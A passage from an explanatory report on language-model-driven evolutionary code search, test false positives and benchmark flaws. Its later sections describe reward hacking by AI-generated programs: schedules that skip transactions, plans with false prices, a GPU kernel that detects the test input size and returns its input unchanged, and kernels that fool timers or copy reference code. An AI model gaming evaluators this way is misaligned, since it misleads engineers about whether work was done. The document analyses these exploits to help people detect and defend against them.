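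AlphaEvolve's best-known matrix result came from a search of this general kind. Its evolved programs looked for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. One program found a method that needs 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, one fewer than the earlier method based on Strassen's 1969 work. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers so that it could check the method exactly.

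In generaliser mode, the program has to construct an object of any size the user asks for. Georgiev and colleagues showed AlphaEvolve its own best solutions for small sizes, hoping it would find a pattern that extended to larger ones. When they wanted readable programs that worked for many sizes, they limited how many of these solutions it could see, and found that less data encouraged more general ideas.

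This mode is harder, but it can return a formula that people can study. For example, AlphaEvolve worked on Kakeya sets in a finite grid, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. It found a three-dimensional construction that works for an infinite family of grid sizes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived and proved an exact formula for the set's size. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

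In four dimensions, the argument used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. A program that works at every size can still be hard to read. For a related problem, Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first construction used complicated surfaces that were difficult to analyse even with Deep Think. The mathematicians simplified the idea and found a better construction themselves.

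AlphaEvolve's cloud service returns ordinary source code that an engineer can open, run and edit. In that sense the code is human-readable, as Beyer (2026) describes it in the service's announcement, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. But ordinary source code can still be hard to interpret, as Georgiev and colleagues found with search-mode programs.

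Search mode suits a company that needs a fixed result, such as a circuit layout or a table of settings. If the company will run the winning program, it needs something closer to generaliser mode.

### Running AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud

To use AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, a customer supplies a seed program with its editable parts marked, a description of the problem, and an evaluator. Google Cloud runs the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. The customer also runs a small program that requests candidates from the service, passes them to the evaluator, which can run anywhere, and sends back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

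According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, AlphaEvolve always maximizes scores, so an engineer who wants a faster program has to submit its running time as a negative number. The evaluator can also send short notes, such as "Latency regression of 3% observed on large dataset", to help the model with later attempts. With several metrics, the engineer can set how often the service picks parents from the Pareto frontier.

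The customer's software also has to protect against faulty candidate programs. Google recommends stopping any that run for more than 30 minutes and giving them a very low score. It also recommends checking the code before running it and rejecting any that uses certain risky Python functions, including those that run text as code.

A search generates 100 programs by default and can generate up to 100,000. At most 30 can be in progress at once, and a search can last at most seven days. With a slow evaluator, a search runs out of time long before it reaches 100,000 programs. If each evaluation took 30 minutes, running 30 at a time would allow only about 10,000 programs in a week. Google recommends keeping the program itself to no more than 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code in total.

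Customers can choose one or two models and set how often the service uses each. If they don't choose, the service uses the current default, which changed three times between June and October 2026 and has been Gemini 4 Argon since October 26. An engineer who ran a search in July without choosing a model and repeats it in December with the same settings will therefore use a different model. The database stores the source code and scores of every candidate and links each one to its parent, so engineers can return to abandoned branches.

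An engineer can also ask a coding assistant to set up and run the whole search. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-on instructions that guide an assistant from designing the experiment to putting the winning code back into the project. These instructions support only Python, and Google has not yet validated them for changing several marked regions at once.

### OpenEvolve and later systems

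AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several research groups have written open-source alternatives. OpenEvolve, which follows AlphaEvolve closely, combines islands with MAP-Elites and passes error messages on to later attempts, according to its package page. It also fixes its random seeds by default, which makes runs easier to repeat, though a hosted language model may still answer the same prompt differently.

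OpenEvolve uses settings chosen before the run to control how often it explores new ideas and how often it refines good programs, which can be a problem when a search needs different settings at different stages. A standard test for these systems is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve does well on this problem only if someone stops it after 100 rounds and restarts it with settings for refinement.

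ShinkaEvolve is designed to get good results from fewer candidates. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes two main ways of choosing parents. The first uses only a program's rank. With four programs and a typical setting, the best has a 48% chance of being chosen, and the others have chances of 24%, 16% and 12%. The second also favors programs that have been parents less often. It converts each program's score to a value between 0 and 1, with the median score at 0.5, and divides this value by one plus the program's number of offspring. A median program with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. A strong program with a value of 0.9 and nine offspring gets 0.09, so the system is more than five times as likely to choose the median one.

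To avoid evaluating near-copies, ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with others on the same island. If one is very similar, it uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful. ShinkaEvolve chooses among several language models according to how much their recent edits improved on the parent and the seed. At regular intervals, another model summarises what has worked and adds recommendations to the prompts. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after evaluating fewer than 150 programs.

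*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system, unrelated to another of the same name. To refine a program, the system chooses a parent by rank and shows the model that parent's recent ancestors. To explore, it chooses a parent at random, leaves out the ancestors so that the model is less tied to the old approach, and has another model rewrite the instructions. It explores more often when progress stalls. It copies good programs between islands (separately evolving populations) but never an island's best, so that the islands don't all converge on the same program.

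CodeEvolve saved money mainly by using a cheaper model. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, it beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models.

During a search, AdaEvolve changes how often each island explores, gives more of the budget to productive islands, and asks a language model for new tactics when all the islands stall. To compare islands fairly, it measures their gains against the best score on any island. Suppose one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5. Relative to their own scores, the gains are 10% and 50%. Relative to the best score of 100, they are 10% and 0.5%, so the first island counts as more productive.

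The first adjustment may matter less than it appears to. With the formula and settings in *AdaEvolve*, an island explores about 70% of the time when it is stalled and about 65% of the time when it improves its best score by 10% at every step. The system also still requests new tactics when gains are that small, which suggests that tactics play a part in most of a typical run.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the search strategy as well as the programs. A strategy is the set of rules for choosing the parent, the other programs in the prompt, and the kind of change to request. The search starts by choosing programs at random. After a set number of candidates, EvoX checks how much the best score has improved. If the gain is too small, a model writes a new strategy based on how earlier ones performed and on the current population. The programs found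 so far stay in the database.

This is useful when a search needs to move from small improvements to a different method. One task was to distribute AI models among graphics processors. Refining a rule that always chose the least busy processor soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a packing problem.

On the circle problem, EvoX and AdaEvolve both report a total of 2.636 for their own systems and 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. But Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's total as 2.6358, which also rounds to 2.636. Any real difference is therefore smaller than the reported 0.001, and results on this problem are weak evidence of which system is better.

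Comparing the systems by the number of candidates also leaves out the extra model calls that some of them make. ShinkaEvolve uses these calls to check for near-copies and summarise progress, and EvoX uses them to write strategies. The calls are worthwhile if each evaluation takes hours on expensive hardware. If a candidate takes a fraction of a second to test, as a sorting function might, it may be more efficient to skip them and test more candidates.

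## Why tests let wrong programs through, and why more attempts do not fix it

In both kinds of search, tests have to separate a few correct programs from many wrong ones. An engineer can trust a program that passes more when the tests are stricter and when the model writes correct programs more often.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 candidate programs for a task and 5% of them are correct. All 5,000 correct programs pass the tests, but so do 2% of the 95,000 wrong ones, which adds 1,900 false positives. Of the 6,900 programs that pass, about 72% are correct.

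On a harder task, only 0.1% of the 100,000 candidates are correct. All 100 correct programs pass, but so do 2% of the 99,900 wrong ones, or 1,998 programs. Only about 5% of the passing programs are therefore correct. The tests are as strict as before, but correct programs are much rarer. The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where even a fairly accurate test can give more false positives than true positives.

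In general, let p be the share of candidates that are correct and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. If every correct candidate passes, the share of passing programs that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Suppose a fraction p of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass a fraction f of the wrong ones. A program that passes is more likely wrong than right whenever f exceeds p / (1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, its tests can let through no more than about one in 1,000 wrong programs for a passing program to have at least even odds of being right.

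### What a thousand attempts change

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. Extra attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. The table follows the harder task and assumes that the system returns one passing program at random, or nothing if none pass.

| Attempts | At least one candidate is correct | At least one candidate passes | System returns a correct program | System returns a wrong program |
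|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 19% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 88% | 4.2% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 4.8% | 95% |

The second column shows pass@k, which rises from 9.5% at 100 attempts to 63% at 1,000, but the engineer's chance of receiving a correct program barely changes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result that the chance of returning a correct program after N attempts is the share from the formula multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>, where s is the chance that a single candidate passes. The multiplier approaches 1 as N grows, so more attempts can't raise the chance above the share from the formula. Iyengar also shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with tests that never accept a wrong program. If f is 2%, the reduction is at most 6 percentage points after three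 attempts, so an engineer who makes only a few attempts can almost ignore the problem.

### When the assumptions fail

Tests often reject correct programs too. If a share t of the correct candidates passes, the formula becomes

t p / (t p + (1 − p) f)

If the tests reject half of the correct programs, the share of passing programs that are correct falls from 72% to 57% on the easier task and from 4.8% to 2.4% on the harder one. Rejecting correct answers matters much less when the checker never accepts a wrong one, as with a proof checker, because the system can keep trying until a correct answer passes.

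When a model makes few attempts, a strict check can lower the success rate. Iyengar studied a coding agent's recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues and a judge model's rating of each attempt. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the attempts that the judge accepted reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Repeating a check may add little, because the mistakes tend to be the same each time. The eight-item sorter would pass a second run of the same short lists. Judge models vary more, but they miss some of the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting did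 filter out wrong answers, and nine calls improved the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of mixing them. Iyengar calculated that mixing two small models would add 5 points on the MATH benchmark if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

For the searches engineers run, the weakest assumption is probably that the system chooses at random among passing programs, but it normally returns the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that, with enough attempts, the success rate then depends only on what share of the programs at the very top of the ranking are correct. Those programs may be more or less reliable than the average passing program. When the score is speed, there is reason to expect them to be less reliable, because a program that skips part of the work is often faster.

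On the easier task, 5,000 correct programs and 1,900 wrong ones pass the tests. Suppose that 1% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones reach the highest speed. The fastest group then has 50 correct programs and 190 wrong ones, so only 21% of it is correct. A search that finds just one passing program has a 72% chance of being right, but a very large search will almost certainly find and choose a program from the fastest group, which lowers the chance to about 21%.

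Evolutionary search also breaks the assumption that candidates are independent. A wrong program that passes the tests with a high score can become a parent, and its descendants may inherit the fault. Iyengar's formula leaves out this dependence, so it can't predict how often an evolutionary search returns a wrong program.

### The ceiling for weaker models

Brown and colleagues' results suggested that extra attempts could make up for a weaker model. In their most extreme case, coverage of contest problems by Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. But they used the same tests to choose and grade the programs, so they could not detect any false positives.

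Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, chose programs using the original tests from HumanEval and a similar benchmark called MBPP. They then checked whether the chosen programs were correct using extended versions of both benchmarks, which have many more tests. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Code Llama 7B, to GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

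Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models than from stronger ones. Many of the weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. This happens whenever the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are. In the worked example, a model that gets the harder task right 5% of the time without any tests beats the weaker model, which can reach at most 4.8%.

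The size of the effect depends heavily on the tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the gap between models. In one false positive, Code Llama 7B's program for sorting number words such as "three" and "one" put them in order but dropped repeated words. False positives followed instructions on naming and comments less often than correct programs, so untidy code may be a weak warning sign.

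Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does harm. Their simplified model uses figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and that the language model solves easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%. The tests accept 25% of wrong programs, and the system stops at the first program that passes.

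With these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. Most easy tasks are finished on that attempt, so 83% of the tasks that need a second one are hard. A program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third is correct 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is not worth making, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a passing program must be correct at least 80% of the time to be worth accepting, so the system should stop after one attempt.

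At that fourfold ratio, the best number of attempts in the experiments with real samples was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At lower ratios, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B did, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Across 17 models on HumanEval with the original tests, f rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The difference in measures explains why this result seems at first to contradict the finding about weaker models, even though Iyengar presents it as a replication.

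Both findings can hold at once. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably subtler and harder to catch. If a weak model gets a hard task right once in 200 attempts and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, only 25% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model gets the task right 60% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 83% of its passing programs are correct. An engineer who moves to a stronger model should measure f again, because the old value may be far too low.

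### Three times researchers rechecked passing programs

GenProg, the repair system whose fix for a sorting function was to return an empty list, was reputed to repair about half the bugs it tried. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the published patches of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

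| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop came from faulty test scripts. Some ignored the program's output and checked only that it had finished without reporting an error. The second drop came from tests that covered too little. Of GenProg's 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Some of the patches introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues also built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as the other three systems.

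They then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on those bugs. It found no patches, possibly because it could not have written a correct one for most of these bugs. A later system could in principle express correct fixes for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have generated only 3 of those fixes. When p is zero, every program that passes is a false positive, however strict the tests are.

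Giving a repair system more kinds of edit raises the chance that its search includes a correct patch. But *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) warned that it may also make correct patches harder to distinguish from wrong ones that pass the tests. Researchers who use language models for repair still check patches by hand. For *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two authors inspected every passing patch. The researchers began with 200 attempts per bug but cut this to 30 because most passing patches appeared within the first 30.

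Li and colleagues ran into false positives when they assembled the contest problems for AlphaCode. The contest site Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the tests they could collect lacked long inputs. Long inputs are the most likely to expose a program like the eight-item sorter, or an algorithm that is correct but far too slow. With these tests, an estimated 62% of accepted solutions were wrong.

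To fix this, they made new tests by altering existing inputs. They also kept only validation and test problems that had at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different outputs among them. Requiring two different outputs stops a program from passing by always printing the same answer. The estimated rate fell to 4%. AlphaCode's results on Codeforces itself were unaffected, because the site ran its own full tests.

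HumanEval had only 9.6 tests per task on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764.1, creating the HumanEval+ benchmark. For each task, ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made about 1,000 more by slightly changing these, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution supplied the correct outputs.

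One task was to return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the items and then converted them to a set, a structure that doesn't keep its contents in order. The items happened to come out sorted in the original tests, so the program passed.

GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. The original tests accepted 145 and the extended tests accepted 125, so the original tests missed 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs. The original tests missed only 1 of Vicuna-7B's 146 wrong programs, which fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

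With more attempts, the gap between Vicuna-7B's scores on the original and extended tests widened. With one attempt per task, it passed the original tests 10.9% of the time and the extended tests 10.3% of the time. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the original tests on 42.3% of tasks, but only 35.0% of tasks had one that passed the extended tests. So on about one in six of the tasks it appeared to solve, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, and no method of choosing among them could have found a correct program.

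Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because of a missing pair of brackets. A search that takes its expected answers from the seed program has the same weakness, since it will reject a candidate that corrects one of the seed's mistakes.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests for large software projects may also accept only one of the many valid ways to fix an issue. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to avoid this problem. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 issues from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

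OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is that tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required code details that the task didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

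The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10% (*SWE-bench Verified*). It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The second reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that its training data had included the project's release notes, which mention the parameter.

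These two faults make each other worse. If the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, a model that works out its own correct fix will fail where one that has memorised the published fix would pass. Using such tests to choose among many attempts would therefore favour memorised fixes over correct new ones. A patch that passes may still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports maintainers' own judgements on this question.

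OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because of overly strict tests, missing or misleading instructions, or tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

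Tests for small, well-defined tasks are more reliable. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced programmers checked 100 repairs that had passed the tests and found none wrong. In a second check of 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference solution, 4 (1.85%) were wrong. The paper cites a higher figure, 6.5% of a sample of 101, for tasks where models complete code instead of repairing it. These figures depend on the model as well as the tests. If a model usually repairs the bug, few wrong programs reach the tests, and even weak tests will look reliable.

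### What stronger tests buy

The next table recalculates the share of passing programs that are correct, using stricter tests on the same two tasks.

| Wrong programs that pass | Easier task (5% of candidates correct) | Harder task (0.1% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 4.8% |
| 0.2% | 96% | 33% |
| 0.02% | 99.6% | 83% |

A tenfold improvement in the tests removes most of the risk on the easier task, but even a hundredfold improvement is not enough on the harder one. The tests for the harder task could let through only about one in every 19,000 wrong programs if a passing program is to be 95% likely to be correct.

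Stricter tests also make extra attempts more useful. When 2% of wrong programs pass the tests, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 on the harder task raises the chance of getting a correct program from 4.2% to 4.8%. When only 0.02% pass, the same increase in attempts raises the chance from 9% to 58%.

With stricter tests, the search will also return no program more often. After 100 attempts on the harder task, the search returns a wrong program 84% of the time with the looser tests. With the stricter tests, it returns a wrong program 2% of the time and no program 89% of the time. Getting no program is usually better than getting a wrong one, because the engineer keeps the old program and knows that the search has failed.

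A small set of well-chosen tests can be almost as strict as a large one. Liu and colleagues cut their extended tests from 764 per task to about 16, and GPT-4's score rose only from 76.2% to 78.0%. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on a much weaker set, which was chosen to run as many branches of the code as the full tests did.

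An engineer can estimate f by collecting programs known to be wrong and counting how many pass. If none of 300 pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that f is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that f is below one in 19,000 would take about 57,000 wrong programs, with none passing.

Mutation testing can produce many wrong programs by planting one small fault at a time in a correct program, but planted faults may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. GPT-4 scored 82.9% when Liu and colleagues chose tests that caught planted faults, and 78.7% when they chose tests that caught wrong programs written by other models. Wrong candidates left over from earlier searches are therefore likely to give a more realistic estimate.

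## Programs that score well without doing the task

An ordinary bug usually makes a program crash or give a wrong answer, so the evaluator rejects it. An exploit instead raises the program's score by skipping something that the evaluator doesn't check, which saves time or other resources. Because a search returns the highest-scoring program, it can return an exploit even when exploits are very rare. If one candidate in 5,000 contains an exploit that outscores every genuine solution, a search of 10,000 independent candidates has an 86% chance of returning an exploit.

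In evolutionary search, a program that exploits the scorer also becomes a starting point for new programs. Later prompts include it as an example of a high-scoring program, and many of the model's edits will leave the exploit in place. Programs that do the task score lower, so the system chooses them less often and may eventually discard them.

Programs can exploit a test without anyone intending it. GenProg, for example, produced its empty list without using a language model. A language model can write much more elaborate exploits, and it can read the evaluator's code if the system gives it access.

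Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts any gain on a proxy measure that doesn't improve the real objective, which would include overfitting. It compares the scores that coding agents can see with their results on held-out tasks. Engineers can make the same comparison whichever definition they use. If the visible score keeps rising and the held-out score doesn't, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is an exploit or overfitting.

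### An audit of 600 searches

Oved and colleagues ran each of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per search. They checked whether the highest-scoring programs had done the task. To avoid rerunning all of the roughly 120,000 candidates, they reran a candidate only if it would beat the best program that had already passed the check, which took about six reruns per search.

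Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. One of the three also accepted programs that did the task but misreported the resources they used.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 300 database transactions | A schedule with 3 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between cloud regions (Cloudcast) | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
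| Copying data between cloud regions (Cloudcast) | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points inside a triangle | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |

In the transaction task, schedules that finish sooner score higher, and AdaEvolve found an exploit that scheduled only three transactions and left out the rest. The exploit scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored about 4,400. It made AdaEvolve look five times as good as independent sampling, but once the researchers removed it, the advantage was 2%. EvoX's 40 winners had all included every transaction, and its advantage stayed at 4%. Anyone choosing between the two systems by their original scores would have picked AdaEvolve because of the exploit.

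Only 2.5% of the transaction runs ended with the exploit, but engineers often run a search several times and keep the best result. At that rate, the best of 10 runs has a 22% chance of being an exploit, and the best of 40 has a 64% chance. In the worst run, more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score, and the top 69 distinct programs all used the exploit, so an engineer who compared the ten best would have found that they agreed.

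The exploit may also depend on the model. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, every winning schedule they checked was complete.

The false prices in Cloudcast were harder to detect. Each candidate planned a route for the data, and the evaluator added up the price of each link. However, the evaluator took those prices from the candidate's submitted plan instead of the original network, so a plan could deliver all the data and be scored at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program produced the same false price, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the original one to find the fault.

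PRISM had the most exploits, but they caused the least trouble because its logs already recorded the share of requests that each program answered. The researchers could therefore exclude the exploits without rerunning anything. They found no exploits in the two geometry tasks, where the evaluators check the position of every circle or point.

### Conditions checked only at sample points

The loophole that Georgiev and colleagues met, in conditions that an evaluator could test only at certain points, is easy to reproduce.

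Suppose a function must be positive for every x from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.1 at all eleven points, so it passes. At x = 0.05 it equals −0.9. Testing every hundredth instead of every tenth would catch this function, but not one that oscillates ten times as fast. If negative values improve the score, a long search may well find the faster one.

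A reliable check needs a limit on how quickly the function can change. Suppose its slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of a test point, so the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between that point and x. If its value at every test point is greater than Lh/2, it is positive everywhere. In the example, L is 10π and h is 0.1, so each tested value would have to exceed 1.57, but the function's value at those points is only 0.1.

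Georgiev and colleagues call this behaviour a "cheating phenomenon". They also saw it in setups that relied on cheap language models, where programs exploited the models' unreliable answers. Grading candidates with a language model has the same weakness, because a long search can find programs that the model grades wrongly.

### GPU kernels

The best-documented engineering examples come from GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Writing a fast kernel takes rare expertise, and the task looks ideal for automatic search because engineers can check each variant's output against an existing, slower implementation and score the variant by its running time.

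*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 such tasks. In each one, the model must write a faster replacement for a piece of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The main measure is the share of kernels that are both correct and faster than the original by a chosen factor.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside reader then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check. In a statement quoted in the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other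 exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluator and promised to revise the paper.

Seven months later, a Sakana AI team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team first ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and found an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the lost speedup may have been genuine, because they dropped whole tasks, but individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

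Many of the loopholes came from the tasks themselves. Some outputs hardly changed from one random input to the next, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation. Other outputs were so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Each task also used a single input size. The new benchmark varies the input sizes and starting values. On its tasks, the search made individual operations up to 2.5 times as fast.

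Some kernels score well because they reuse the code they are supposed to replace. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model by rewarding it for fast, correct kernels. In early experiments, a small model often copied the original PyTorch code. A stronger model wrote real kernels for the simple steps but left the slow, difficult step in PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions. This blocks the exploit, but it also rules out sensible programs that use a library routine where it is already fast.

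*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found subtler ways that programs scored well without doing the task. One program called the original routine and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. Another ran a kernel but ignored its output. The researchers checked for such programs with a judge model and an automatic analysis of which code each program could reach. The reachability analysis alone probably wouldn't catch the copying kernel, since the program does run it.

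### How much of the speedup was false

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much two weaknesses in KernelBench had inflated its results. They asked seven leading models for five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels ran at 1.43 times PyTorch's speed on average. Under stricter rules, they ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, which was still the best result of the seven models.

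Most of the difference came from the comparison with PyTorch. Recent Nvidia processors have special units for matrix multiplication, and one line of PyTorch code turns them on for ordinary numbers, with a small loss of precision. The original benchmark left them off for PyTorch, so a kernel could look much faster just by using them. Turning them on for PyTorch too affected 23.6% of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the tests. KernelBench used random inputs between 0 and 1. They tested each kernel on those inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This affected 14% of the tasks. Some of the kernels that failed contained exploits, while others had ordinary numerical faults, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how common exploits are.

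One exploit involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. When inputs are between 0 and 1, the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the size used in the tests and, if so, returned it unchanged. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup.

Testing this kernel with negative inputs reveals the fault, but testing it with other input sizes doesn't, because it computes ReLU correctly at those sizes. Zhang and colleagues varied the input values but not the sizes, since tuning a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it faster. Their tests would accept a kernel that works only at the tested size, much as the evaluator in the first example accepted the eight-item sorter. An engineer whose inputs will vary in size needs to test with different sizes as well as different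 values.

How much one exploit inflates the average speedup depends on how researchers calculate that average. If 99 kernels match PyTorch's speed and one appears 374 times as fast, the ordinary average is 4.73. The geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, is 1.06.

The models can write kernels faster than PyTorch's. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a lower-precision number format, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, and GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on tasks that combine several operations.

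### Kernels that mislead the timer

A kernel can also compute the right answer but get a false running time. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes such exploits by coding agents and a defence against each.

| What the program does | Defence |
|---|---|
| Does the work where the timer doesn't measure it | Count the running threads and forbid parallel streams of work |
| Saves the answer from the correctness check and returns it during timing | Supply copied inputs at new memory addresses for every run |
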